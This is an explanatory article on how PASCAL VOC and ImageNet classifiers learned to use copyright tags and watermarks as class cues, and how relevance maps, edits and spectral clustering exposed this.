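# Copyright tags and watermarks as class cues in PASCAL VOC and ImageNet classifiers

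## What does it mean for a classifier to recognise a class by its watermark?

An image classifier is a program that scores a photograph against each class on a fixed list, such as "horse", "car" or "carton". Developers train it on photographs that people have labelled. Some classifiers trained this way respond to text on the photographs as well as to the objects in them, and two cases are well documented.

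PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of photographs that researchers assembled for a yearly contest in recognising objects. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a small copyright line at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of its horse pictures. A Fisher-vector classifier trained on the collection depended on that line. This type of classifier predates deep learning and summarises small patches of an image in one long list of numbers. When they edited the line out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer detected a horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it detected one.

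The other case is the "carton" class, meaning cardboard boxes, in ImageNet, a far larger collection of labelled pictures from the web. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found that many of the carton pictures used for training have half-transparent Chinese characters over the centre. ResNet-50, a neural network that researchers often use as a baseline, concentrates on this text when it predicts "carton". When Li and colleagues laid different Chinese text over pictures of other things, a prediction of "goldfish" changed to "carton".

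Writers use "tag" and "watermark" almost interchangeably, and Lapuschkin and colleagues use both words for the horse pictures, but the marks differ enough to deserve separate names. A tag is a small copyright or source line in a corner or along an edge, as on the horse pictures. A watermark is semi-transparent text over the picture itself, as on the cartons. Some pictures have both. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that carton pictures often also have a domain name or timestamp in the bottom-right corner.

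The phrase "stock-photo watermark" fits the carton marks only loosely. A picture agency stamps its name over a preview to stop people using the picture without paying. Li and colleagues report that the text in the carton images names carton factories or a contact person at one, so these are most likely product photographs that sellers put online to advertise boxes. They conjecture that boxes and such text appear together across the web, and that this link came into ImageNet from there.

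### What training on labelled pictures rewards

Training adjusts a classifier's internal settings to bring its scores for each picture closer to the correct label. The label "horse" applies to the whole picture, and nothing in training separates the pixels of the animal from those of a meadow, a fence or a line of text in the corner. Any pattern that appears more often under one label than under the others therefore helps to reduce the error. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces this to discriminative learning, in which a model learns to tell classes apart without learning what a typical member of each looks like, so any feature that separates the classes in the training data is enough.

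A tag can greatly raise the estimated chance that a picture contains a horse. Of the 5,011 training pictures in VOC 2007, 287 contain a horse, so the chance is 5.7% for a picture we haven't seen. Suppose that a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag and (to invent a figure) that 1% of the others do. Then about 57 tagged pictures contain a horse and 47 don't, so a tagged picture has about a 55% chance of containing one. Seeing the tag multiplies the odds of a horse by twenty because the tag is twenty times as common on horse pictures as on others.

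In ImageNet, where the average class accounts for one picture in a thousand, the same twentyfold ratio would raise the chance only to about 2%. But a classifier also uses the rest of the picture, so a mark can matter a good deal even where it would be nearly useless alone. If the rest of a picture makes a carton and some other container equally likely, a twentyfold ratio raises the chance of a carton to 95%, provided that the mark occurs independently of the picture's other contents within each class.

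A cue has to be easy to pick up as well as frequent. A tag looks nearly the same on every picture, while horses differ in colour, pose and distance and may be partly hidden. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the Fisher-vector classifier's heavy use of context to simple, easily learned features that are not part of the animal.

### Clever Hans and the notion of a shortcut

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic for audiences in Germany in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse gave correct answers by reacting to involuntary movements of the people around it rather than by calculating.

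Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compare classifiers that predict the right class for the wrong reason to the horse Clever Hans. Such a classifier relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the object. Relying on a shortcut is called "Clever Hans" behaviour.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts more strictly, as decision rules, which they group by the pictures on which they work. Developers normally set aside some labelled pictures at random to test the finished classifier. A rule that works on the training pictures but fails on the test pictures is overfitted. A shortcut works on both sets but fails on pictures that differ systematically from them, while the intended rule works on those too.

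"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the positions changed. At least three rules fitted the training pictures. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures with the same arrangement, so testing on those pictures could not show which rule the network had learned.

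The training data cannot settle the matter either. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) draws on a 2022 result by Lin and colleagues that two causal accounts of a dataset can imply the same training data but differ on which feature is stable. A person knows that a copyright line has nothing to do with being a horse, but that knowledge has to come from outside the pictures and their labels.

Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that connecting horses with a source tag is perfectly valid within this dataset, so one might argue that the classifier has made no mistake. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) goes further, arguing that the line between an artefact and a harmless feature often depends on what people expect of the model and what they know about the subject. Water under a boat is hard to place because boats are usually on water, but the tag and the watermark are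 clearly artefacts, since cropping the corner of a photograph does not remove the horse.

### The two datasets and their scores

*The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes the VOC 2007 dataset, which consists of 9,963 photographs from Flickr with labels for 20 classes. A picture can have several labels, so a photograph of someone riding a horse counts for both "horse" and "person". Half of the pictures are for training and half for testing. The guide that came with the data, Everingham and Winn's *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (2007), states that each class is about as common in one half as in the other. Of the 4,952 test pictures, 274 contain a horse.

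For each class, a contestant's program had to output its confidence that a picture contained at least one object of that class. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a program that always answered "no horse" would be right on 94% of the test pictures.

The organisers used average precision (AP) instead. AP ranks all the test pictures from most to least confident for one class, such as horse, and measures how well the ranking puts pictures with a horse ahead of those without. Precision at a given rank is the share of pictures up to that point that contain a horse, and recall is the share of all the horse pictures that have appeared by then. VOC 2007 finds the best precision at or above each of eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) and averages the eleven values.

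Suppose a classifier ranks five test pictures, and the two that show horses come first and third. At rank one, precision is 1 and recall is one half, which covers the six recall levels from 0 to 0.5. At rank three, precision is two thirds and recall is 1, which covers the remaining five levels. The AP is (6 × 1 + 5 × 2/3) / 11, or about 0.85. If a tag on the lower-ranked horse picture moved it up to rank two, the AP would be 1.

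ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet that Li and colleagues and most other researchers use, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training pictures. Its validation set, which researchers use as their test, has 50 pictures per class (*SwordBench*, 2026). Each picture has one label, so researchers can use a simpler measure called top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures whose highest-scoring class is the correct one. A classifier that gets three pictures right and mistakes a fourth, of a teapot, for a carton has a top-1 accuracy of 75%. Each validation picture accounts for two percentage points of its class's accuracy and 0.002 percentage points of the overall accuracy.

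A mark can improve a classifier's VOC score by moving a picture a few places up the list for one class, but it affects the ImageNet score only if it changes which of the 1,000 classes the classifier ranks first.

### Where the mark occurs, and what a test score can then show

The horse tags occur in both the training and test pictures because both halves of VOC 2007 came from the same collection. Relying on the tag therefore raises the AP, so a high AP for horses doesn't show whether a classifier recognises horses or the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the Fisher-vector classifier with a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC. The classifier scored 80.45% AP on horses and the network 81.60%, but they relied on quite different cues, and erasing the tag left the network's prediction unchanged. According to Samek and Müller, the organisers and participants of the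 contest overlooked the tags for many years. Test scores can reveal such a cue only if someone scores the tagged and untagged pictures separately or edits the tags.

In the carton class, the watermark occurs in training pictures but in none of the 50 validation pictures, so here validation accuracy can be a hint that the classifier relies on it. ResNet-50 classifies 48% of the carton pictures correctly, compared with 76% across all classes, and Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the missing watermark.

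The explanation is plausible, but the two percentages do not prove it. With 50 pictures the standard error is about seven points, so a gap of 28 points is unlikely to be chance. However, some classes are harder than others, and a cardboard box is easy to confuse with a crate or a packet, so a low score alone does not identify the cause. The carton watermark is a slightly awkward fit for Geirhos and colleagues' strict definition of a shortcut, because it already fails on the benchmark's own validation pictures. The wider definition, a cue without a stable link to the object, covers both cases.

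Experimenters can also add a mark that was in neither set. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) did this with chest X-rays, giving each of five labels its own symbol. In training, 81% of the images carried the symbols of the labels that applied, 9% carried the symbols of the labels that did not, and 10% carried none. Each label then had two test sets, one with its symbol on every image to which the label applied and one with its symbol on every image to which it did not. A model that relies too heavily on the symbols will do very well on the first set and very badly on the second, and the difference measures that reliance directly.

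*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* applies a similar idea to other people's trained models. Its ImageNet-W test set adds a Chinese-character watermark to each ImageNet validation picture. Since the photograph stays the same, any change in the score comes from the added text. Accuracy could fall partly because the text covers the object, but that doesn't explain a rise in predictions of "carton" as easily.

How visible an added mark should be is a choice too. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021) describes a method for spoiling a dataset as training material, in which handwritten digits that encode the class number go onto every training picture. The blending follows a formula that describes semi-transparent text in general:

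x′ = αM + (1 − α)Mx + (1 − M)x

Here x is the original picture, and M is 1 where the digit has ink and 0 elsewhere. Pixels outside the ink don't change. Each pixel inside it becomes a mixture of ink and picture, where α is the proportion of ink. The digit is invisible when α is 0 and hides the picture beneath it when α is 1.

Adding marks to images gives a clean measurement of whether a model can learn a certain cue or responds to one, but it doesn't measure how many collections already contain such a cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a test built around one known shortcut can confirm that a model avoids that shortcut, but not that it uses the right features instead.

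An added mark may also mislead by influencing a model more strongly than a naturally occurring one would. Anders and colleagues contrast natural marks with backdoors, in which an attacker adds a mark to pictures of various classes and changes their labels to a target class. The mark is then the only thing in the picture that agrees with the label. A tag on a horse picture nearly always comes with a horse, so they expect it to influence the model much less. The X-ray experiment is closer to the natural case, because the images keep their true labels and the symbols are sometimes misleading.

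## How does a relevance map trace a class score back to a tag?

Erasing or adding a mark tests whether a classifier responds to it, but someone has to think of the mark first. A relevance map, a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to a class score, can help people find such marks. For example, a bright patch over an empty corner of a photograph shows them where to look. Lapuschkin and colleagues mapped the horse pictures with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the classifier, layer by layer. The backward pass retraces each step of the forward one, so following it requires knowing how the Fisher-vector classifier computes its score.

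### From a photograph to a class score

The classifier first resizes the photograph so that neither side exceeds 480 pixels, and converts it to grey. It covers the picture with a dense grid of overlapping squares and computes a SIFT descriptor for each. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) divides a square into 4 × 4 cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell, which gives 128 numbers. The cells are 4, 6, 8 or 10 pixels wide, so the squares are 16 to 40 pixels wide. The squares are always upright, so a line of text that looks the same in every picture produces very similar descriptors.

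Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training descriptors vary most, then reduces each descriptor from 128 numbers to 80.

The next step compares the descriptors with a Gaussian mixture, a set of 256 bell-shaped clouds that the developers have fitted to the descriptors of the training pictures. Each cloud, or component, stands for a common kind of patch. Component k has a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ in each of the 80 dimensions, and a weight πₖ, which is roughly the share of descriptors that belong to it. The clouds overlap, so a descriptor l can belong partly to several of them, and γₖ is the degree to which it belongs to component k. As Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, in *Analyzing Classifiers*, set out, each descriptor then yields three statistics per component:

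weight: (γₖ − πₖ) / √πₖ

mean: γₖ (l − μₖ) / (σₖ √πₖ)

spread: γₖ ((l − μₖ)² / σₖ² − 1) / √(2πₖ)

The classifier averages each statistic over all the descriptors. The first average measures whether the picture has more patches of this kind than usual, the second how they differ from the typical patch, and the third whether they vary more than usual. If a descriptor is two standard deviations above the mean in some dimension, the second statistic is (l − μₖ)/σₖ = 2 and the third is 2² − 1 = 3, before the weighting. For each component, the first statistic is a single number and the other two have 80 each, so 256 components give 256 × 161 = 41,216 numbers.

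The classifier does this eight times, once for the whole picture, once for each of three strips and once for each of four quarters (the 1 × 1, 3 × 1 and 2 × 2 grids). If the strips are horizontal, a tag in the bottom-left corner falls in the whole picture, the bottom strip and the bottom-left quarter. The quarter has about a fourth as many descriptors as the whole picture, so the tag counts for about four times as much in its averages. Each area also has its own entries in the final vector. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this encourages the classifier to concentrate on the few entries that go best with the label, and so become biased towards certain positions.

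Joining the eight sets gives a vector of 329,728 numbers. The formulas in a 2016 paper on the same classifier use only the mean and the spread, which would make the total 327,680. Power normalisation then replaces each entry with the square root of its absolute value and keeps the sign, so 0.04 becomes 0.2 and −0.0001 becomes −0.01. This narrows the gap between the few large entries and the many small ones. Finally, length normalisation scales the vector to length 1.

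Finally, a linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the products and a constant:

f(x) = b + Σ_d w_d φ_d

Here φ_d is entry d of the normalised vector, w_d its weight and b the constant. Each of the 20 classes has its own SVM, and a score above zero means the classifier has detected the class. The mean AP over the classes was 59.99% on the VOC 2007 test pictures.

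### Passing relevance back through one layer

The last step is easy to explain because the score is a sum of products w_d φ_d, each of which is the contribution of one Fisher vector entry. But a person looking at a photograph can't interpret these entries, so LRP traces the contributions back to the pixels.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method as a set of constraints that several different formulas can meet. The main one is conservation. Every unit in a layer receives a share of the score, called its relevance, and the total stays the same from one layer to the next. At the end, the relevances R_p of all the pixels p add up to the score:

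Σ_p R_p = f(x)

Relevance values add up to the class score, so summing them over a region, such as the rectangle around a tag, shows how much of the score came from that region.

Conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. Suppose two inputs contribute +3 and −1 to a score of 2. Relevances of 1.5 and 0.5 also add up to 2, but they wrongly present the second input as evidence for the class. Bach and colleagues reject a formula of this kind and ask that positive relevance mean evidence for the class and negative relevance mean evidence against it. The natural relevances here are 3 and −1.

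For a layer in the middle of the classifier, let z_ij be the amount that input i contributes to output j, let z_j be the sum of all the contributions to that output, and let R_j be the relevance that the output has already received. The basic rule splits R_j in proportion to the contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j

The sum over j appears because one input usually feeds several outputs and collects relevance from each of them.

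The basic rule breaks down when the contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute +3 and −2.99 to an output with a relevance of 4, their sum is 0.01, and the rule gives them relevances of 1,200 and −1,196. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

With ε = 1, the two inputs receive about 11.9 and −11.8. However, ε absorbs some of the relevance, and a very large ε would absorb nearly all of it. Suppose that three inputs contribute +3, −1 and +2 to an output with a relevance of 4. The contributions add up to 4, and adding ε makes the denominator 5, so the inputs receive 3/5 × 4 = 2.4, −1/5 × 4 = −0.8 and 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. These add up to 3.2, and ε has absorbed the remaining 0.8.

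The alpha-beta rule avoids both problems by treating the positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) R_j, with α − β = 1

The plus sign marks the positive contributions and their sum, and the minus sign the negative ones. With α = 2 and β = 1, the first input in the example receives 2 × 3/5 × 4 = 4.8, the third receives 3.2, and the second, as the only negative one, receives −4. The total is again 4. (Some papers write the rule with a plus sign before β, and β = −1 then means the same thing.)

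| Rule | Input +3 | Input −1 | Input +2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4.8 | −4 | 3.2 | 4 |

The rules agree on which inputs count for or against the class, but they differ a good deal on how strongly. A map therefore depends on both the classifier and the rule, and a comparison of two maps should account for the rules used. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule with these settings throughout their fine-tuned network, and a mixture of rules for the Fisher-vector classifier.

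Relevance also differs from sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two on a network that plays the video game Breakout. The sensitivity maps were strongest around the ball, where its presence would have changed the network's output most, while the LRP maps were strongest on the ball itself. Someone looking for a tag that has already raised the score needs a relevance map.

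### Back through the Fisher-vector classifier

*Analyzing Classifiers* extended LRP to Fisher vectors. Bach and colleagues had already covered "bag of words" classifiers in general, which summarise local descriptors in one vector, but in practice their formula suited descriptors that only add to an entry. Each entry of a Fisher vector is an average of positive and negative amounts, which can cancel.

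The backward pass has three steps. The first goes from the score to the entries of the vector. Entry d receives its own product and an equal share of the constant, where D is the number of entries:

R_d = w_d φ_d + b / D

This step loses no relevance, because the score is exactly the sum of these terms. Power normalisation changes each entry separately, and length normalisation divides all entries by the same number, so the relevance of each normalised entry passes unchanged to the original one.

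The second step goes from the entries to the local descriptors. Let m_d(l) be the amount that descriptor l adds to entry d. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of each entry among the descriptors, and each descriptor then collects what it receives from all the entries:

R_l = Σ_d m_d(l) / (Σ_l′ m_d(l′) + ε · sign(Σ_l′ m_d(l′))) · R_d

The +3, −1 and +2 in the worked example could be the contributions of three descriptors to one entry. If that entry counted towards "horse", the descriptor that contributed −1 would receive negative relevance. *Analyzing Classifiers* reports maps for ε = 1 and ε = 100, and later work on the same classifier used 100. Because the epsilon rule absorbs some relevance, the values in a Fisher-vector map may not add up exactly to the score.

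In the third step, each descriptor divides its relevance equally among the pixels of its square, and each pixel adds up what it receives from every square that covers it:

R_p = Σ_l R_l / |area(l)|, over all descriptors l whose square covers p

Under this scheme, a tag appears bright on the map if the descriptors on it contributed to entries with large positive products. On many of the horse pictures, the brightest part of the map was the corner with the tag.

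### Why the Fisher-vector maps are coarse

The third step is weak because a SIFT descriptor is a set of histograms, which do not record which pixel contributed which part. With no basis for favouring one pixel over another, LRP splits the descriptor's relevance evenly among the pixels it covers, a stopgap known as the "flat" rule. A 16-pixel square spreads its relevance over 256 pixels and a 40-pixel square over 1,600. If a line of text is 10 pixels high, a 40-pixel square that covers it also assigns relevance to 30 rows of pixels without any text. The bright patch on the map is then considerably larger than the tag, so the photograph is needed to identify what the patch contains.

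Bach and colleagues saw the same effect in a test where they knew the right answer. They trained a bag-of-words classifier to tell image tiles that contained at least one polygon from tiles that contained only circles or nothing. The training labels applied to whole tiles and did not give the positions of shapes. The maps still showed positive relevance for pixels near polygons, slightly negative relevance near circles, and relevance close to zero far from any shape. But the colouring spilled over the edges of the shapes because the larger descriptors were 36 pixels wide.

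Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) sharpened the maps in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*. They computed a relevance for each of a descriptor's 80 numbers, rather than one for the whole descriptor, and passed these back through the principal component analysis to the original 128. Each of the square's 16 cells has eight of the 128 numbers, so they added up the relevance of each cell and spread it over only that cell's pixels. This makes the map of each descriptor 16 times as fine. On a picture of chairs, the finer map showed that the classifier relied mostly on the structure of the chairs, which was hard to see in the coarser map.

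Bach and colleagues argue that fine maps show what kind of detail a classifier responds to, such as an edge, while coarse maps show the general region it depends on. A coarse map is enough to find an unexpected tag in a corner.

In a neural network, every pixel has its own weighted connections to the next layer, so the rules can assign relevance to single pixels without splitting it evenly among them. This makes the network's maps sharper, even though its input is only 227 × 227 pixels. Fisher-vector maps therefore look blurrier partly because of the difference in method, and the blur is weak evidence of how precisely either classifier locates an object.

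Most maps scale their colours by dividing every relevance by the largest absolute value in the same picture, so the strongest spot always appears at full brightness, even if the score was low and the spot contributed very little. To compare strengths, Bach and colleagues suggest dividing by the largest value across a set of pictures.

### The perturbation test

A relevance map can look plausible and still be wrong about what the classifier uses. People who judged maps by whether they highlighted the horse would also reject a correct map that highlighted the tag. *Analyzing Classifiers* therefore checked the maps against the classifier's behaviour. If a map is right about which parts of a picture matter most, damaging those parts first should lower the score quickly.

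The test ranks the parts of a picture from most to least relevant, replaces them in that order with random material, and records the class score after each replacement. It repeats this with new random material and averages the results. It then does the same with the parts in random order. A larger area between the original score and the curve of recorded scores means a better ranking.

For the Fisher-vector classifier, the researchers replaced descriptors rather than pixels, because altering pixels can introduce new evidence. A blurred patch may resemble sky or water, and random colours create sharp edges. The researchers drew the replacements from the Gaussian mixture, so that the new descriptors resembled those of real photographs. In each picture where the classifier had correctly detected the class, they replaced the 10,000 highest-ranked descriptors in batches of 100, and they ran this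 procedure five times.

Replacing descriptors in order of relevance lowered the score faster than replacing them in random order. *Analyzing Classifiers* cites this result to justify using the maps to measure what the classifier relies on. The epsilon rule with ε = 100 did best among the variants.

The result supports the second step of the backward pass, from entries to descriptors, but it cannot support the even split over pixels, because the test never altered a pixel. Random order is also an easy baseline to beat, and since the result is an average over many pictures, the maps for some of them could still be misleading. A more direct check for a single picture is to erase the suspected tag and score the picture again.

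### Sorting the maps of a whole class

A person still has to look at the maps, and someone who checks only a handful can easily miss a cue that appears in only some pictures of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the relevance maps of a class by similarity so that a person can look at a few groups instead of hundreds of maps.

The method begins by computing a relevance map for every picture of the class. The pictures differ in size and shape, so it shrinks each map to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results, so the choice of 20 doesn't seem to matter much.

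The third step turns the maps into a network of links. SpRAy connects each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps. For the 274 horse pictures in the test set, the natural logarithm gives about six. Two maps have a link of strength 1 if either is among the other's nearest neighbours, and of strength 0 otherwise. These strengths form a table W, and the strengths of all of a map's links add up to its degree. If D is now the table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the graph Laplacian is

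L = D − W

The Laplacian is useful because it reveals how many separate groups the maps form. Suppose that we give each map i a number v_i. The product vᵀLv equals the sum, over all links, of the link's strength times (v_i − v_j)². If the maps fall into two groups with no links between them, we can give every map in one group the number 1 and every map in the other the number 0, and the sum is zero because no link joins two different numbers. Each separate group accounts for one eigenvalue of L that is exactly zero. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.)

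In practice, a few stray links usually connect the groups, so some eigenvalues are close to zero rather than exactly zero. If four maps A, B, C and D have one link of strength 1 between A and B and another between C and D, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between B and C changes them to 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The jump after the second value, called the eigengap, still indicates two clusters.

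The eigengap disappears when the groups overlap too much. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with random points drawn from four bell curves centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, four eigenvalues were exactly zero. At 0.4 they were no longer all zero, but the gap after the fourth was still clear. At 0.8 there was no distinct gap, so the eigenvalues no longer showed the number of clusters.

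For the VOC classes, SpRAy uses a normalised Laplacian, which makes the eigenvalues comparable between classes with different numbers of pictures. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero. In most classes the second-smallest is considerably larger, which means that the maps form one connected cluster without sharply distinct strategies. A researcher can therefore rank the classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue and begin with those where it is lowest.

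The last step groups the maps into clusters by applying a standard method, such as k-means, to the eigenvectors. A person then looks at the maps and photographs in each cluster and decides what they have in common. Two of the four strategies found in the Fisher-vector classifier's horse maps consisted of detecting the tag. Another tool, t-SNE, can plot the maps in two dimensions with similar maps close together, but this only helps with viewing.

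A person has to judge whether a cluster found by SpRAy is a problem, because a cluster of wheels in pictures of cars would look just as distinct as a cluster of tags. The method also compares where relevance lies on the grid without considering what the photograph shows there. This suits tags, which stay in the same corner from picture to picture. A watermark would be harder to separate from legitimate strategies if its position varied, because its relevance would scatter over different cells, or if it always lay over the middle of the picture, because it would share cells with the object.

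## What did the PASCAL VOC horse classifiers rely on?

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag when they compared two classifiers on the VOC 2007 test pictures, in a study first posted in December 2015. They trained the Fisher-vector classifier on VOC 2007. The other classifier was the reference network of the Caffe software, a neural network already trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They gave it 20 new outputs, one for each VOC class, and fine-tuned it on the 11,530 training pictures of VOC 2012, a later edition of the same contest.

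The network accepts only square pictures of a fixed size. The researchers shrank each picture until its longer side was 256 pixels and filled the rest of the square by repeating the edge pixels. They then cropped the centre and the four corners, each 227 × 227 pixels, and added a mirror image of each crop, which gave ten training examples per picture.

Over all 20 classes the network was clearly better, with a mean AP of 72.12% against 59.99%. (The conference version of the study prints 55.99% for the Fisher-vector classifier, but the scores it lists for the separate classes average 59.99%.) On horses, however, the two were nearly equal, and no other animal class comes close to this:

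| Class | Fisher-vector classifier, AP (%) | Fine-tuned network, AP (%) | Network's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 1.15 |
| Cow | 47.60 | 61.10 | 13.50 |
| Cat | 59.92 | 81.10 | 21.18 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 24.46 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 | 33.89 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 | 34.87 |

AP depends partly on how many test pictures show the class, so scores for different animals are only roughly comparable. But both classifiers ranked the same pictures, so their scores within each row can be compared fairly. The Fisher-vector classifier apparently benefited from something in the horse pictures that the cat and cow pictures lacked. We can't identify it from the scores, because a rider, a fence or a tag would each explain them.

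The problem is also not visible in the scores. When Lapuschkin and colleagues later plotted the two classifiers' APs against each other, the scores differed most for birds, dogs and sheep. They were nearly equal for horses, boats and aeroplanes, although the relevance maps show that the classifiers used quite different cues for all three.

### What the relevance maps showed

On a tagged picture of a horse, the network's relevance lies on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's lies almost entirely in the bottom-left corner, where the tag is. Samek and Müller point out that in a case this extreme, the relevance map of a single test picture is enough to expose the problem.

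A single map could be an exception, so Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged each class's maps over random samples of 47 to 177 pictures. For horses, the Fisher-vector average is strongest along the bottom and in the bottom-left corner, while the network's average is strongest around the centre.

An average map emphasizes cues that appear in the same place across pictures. Horses stand in different parts of different pictures, so their relevance spreads out in the average, while the relevance of a tag adds up in one corner. The average is therefore good evidence that the classifier uses the corner systematically, but it probably exaggerates the tag's importance relative to other cues.

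The boat pictures show a similar contrast. The Fisher-vector classifier relied on the water along the bottom of the picture, and the network relied on the shape of the boat. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a picture of a shipwreck on land. The network still found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck, but the Fisher-vector classifier found strong evidence against one and predicted "aeroplane".

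### Erasing the tag and adding it

To test whether the maps were right, Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from pictures in which the Fisher-vector classifier had correctly detected a horse. The classifier then failed to detect the horse, but the network's score and map hardly changed.

Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote in 2016 that removing the tag changed the Fisher-vector map completely, but in 2019 they wrote that only the relevance in the corner vanished and the rest of the map stayed the same. The colour scale may explain the difference. The strongest spot in a map sets its scale, so once that spot is gone, the remaining relevance looks brighter even if its values haven't changed.

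In the opposite test, the researchers placed a sports car in a picture of a green meadow. The classifier correctly detected no horse, but it detected a horse after they added the tag from the horse pictures.

The horse score rose above zero. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe this as a change from "car" to "horse", which is less cautious because the classifier scores each class separately, and the tag could have raised the horse score without lowering the car score. The meadow may already have provided some evidence for a horse, since many horse pictures have grass in them, so the same tag on a car in a garage might not have been enough.

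These edits show that the tag can determine the result for particular pictures. To see its effect on the whole class, the researchers split the horse pictures in the test set into those with and without a tag, and ranked each group against all the pictures without horses. The Fisher-vector classifier's recall was considerably higher for the tagged pictures, while the network's was about the same for both groups. If the tagged pictures had been easier for some other reason, such as a clearer view of the animal, the network should have done better on them too.

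This kind of comparison can still mislead. Lapuschkin and colleagues took the design from a 2018 study by Rajalingham and colleagues, which compared neural networks with people and monkeys, and also applied it to brightness, the horse's size and pose, and the presence of a hurdle. Both classifiers seemed to do better on pictures with a hurdle, but the relevance maps showed that only the Fisher-vector classifier used the hurdle itself. The network used the rider's knees and the horse, which was often photographed from the front in mid-jump. Hurdles and this pose tend to appear together, so sorting the pictures by only one of them can make it appear to help. The evidence about the tag is safer because the edits changed nothing else in the pictures.

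### Four ways of detecting a horse

The tag can't be the whole explanation for the classifier's high AP on horses, since about four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to find out what else the classifier relied on. The Fisher-vector maps fell into four groups:

- maps with relevance on a horse and rider
- maps with relevance on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
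- maps with relevance on the tag in landscape pictures
- maps with relevance on the tag in portrait pictures

The two tag groups probably reflect how SpRAy works rather than two different cues that the classifier learned. On SpRAy's square grid, a tag of a given size takes up more of the width in a portrait picture than in a landscape one, so their maps look different even though the cue is the same.

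Whether a classifier should rely on hurdles is harder to judge than whether it should rely on the copyright tag. Many of the horse pictures come from show-jumping events, where a hurdle is a good sign that a horse is nearby, but a hurdle isn't part of the animal and most horses never jump one.

SpRAy separated these groups because the classifier treated the pictures differently, and clustering the photographs did not reveal them. The Fisher-vector maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues, which indicates several separate clusters. For the photographs and the network's maps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates one connected cluster. The photographs clustered loosely by scene and colour, and a tag covering few pixels changes little of either.

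Horses also came first when the researchers ranked the Fisher-vector classifier's classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue. Boats came second, with a noticeable gap before cars in third. For the network's maps, horses came only sixth. The Fisher-vector ranking would have pointed someone unaware of the tag towards the right class, but the researchers already knew about the tag from their earlier study, so this wasn't a blind test of the method.

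### A measure of context that missed the tag

Before they had SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues tried to measure how much each classifier relies on the surroundings of an object. PASCAL VOC comes with bounding boxes, which are rectangles that people drew tightly around the objects. The outside-inside relevance ratio compares the average positive relevance of a pixel outside the boxes with that of a pixel inside them:

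μ = (Σ_q R_q / |P_out|) / (Σ_p R_p / |P_in|)

Here P_out is the set of pixels outside the boxes, indexed by q, and P_in is the set inside them, indexed by p. A ratio near zero means the classifier relies on the object, and a ratio above 1 means background pixels have more relevance on average than object pixels. If the box covers 40% of a picture and contains 55% of the relevance, the average is 55/40 inside the box and 45/60 outside it. The ratio is then about 0.55, even though nearly half of the relevance lies outside the box.

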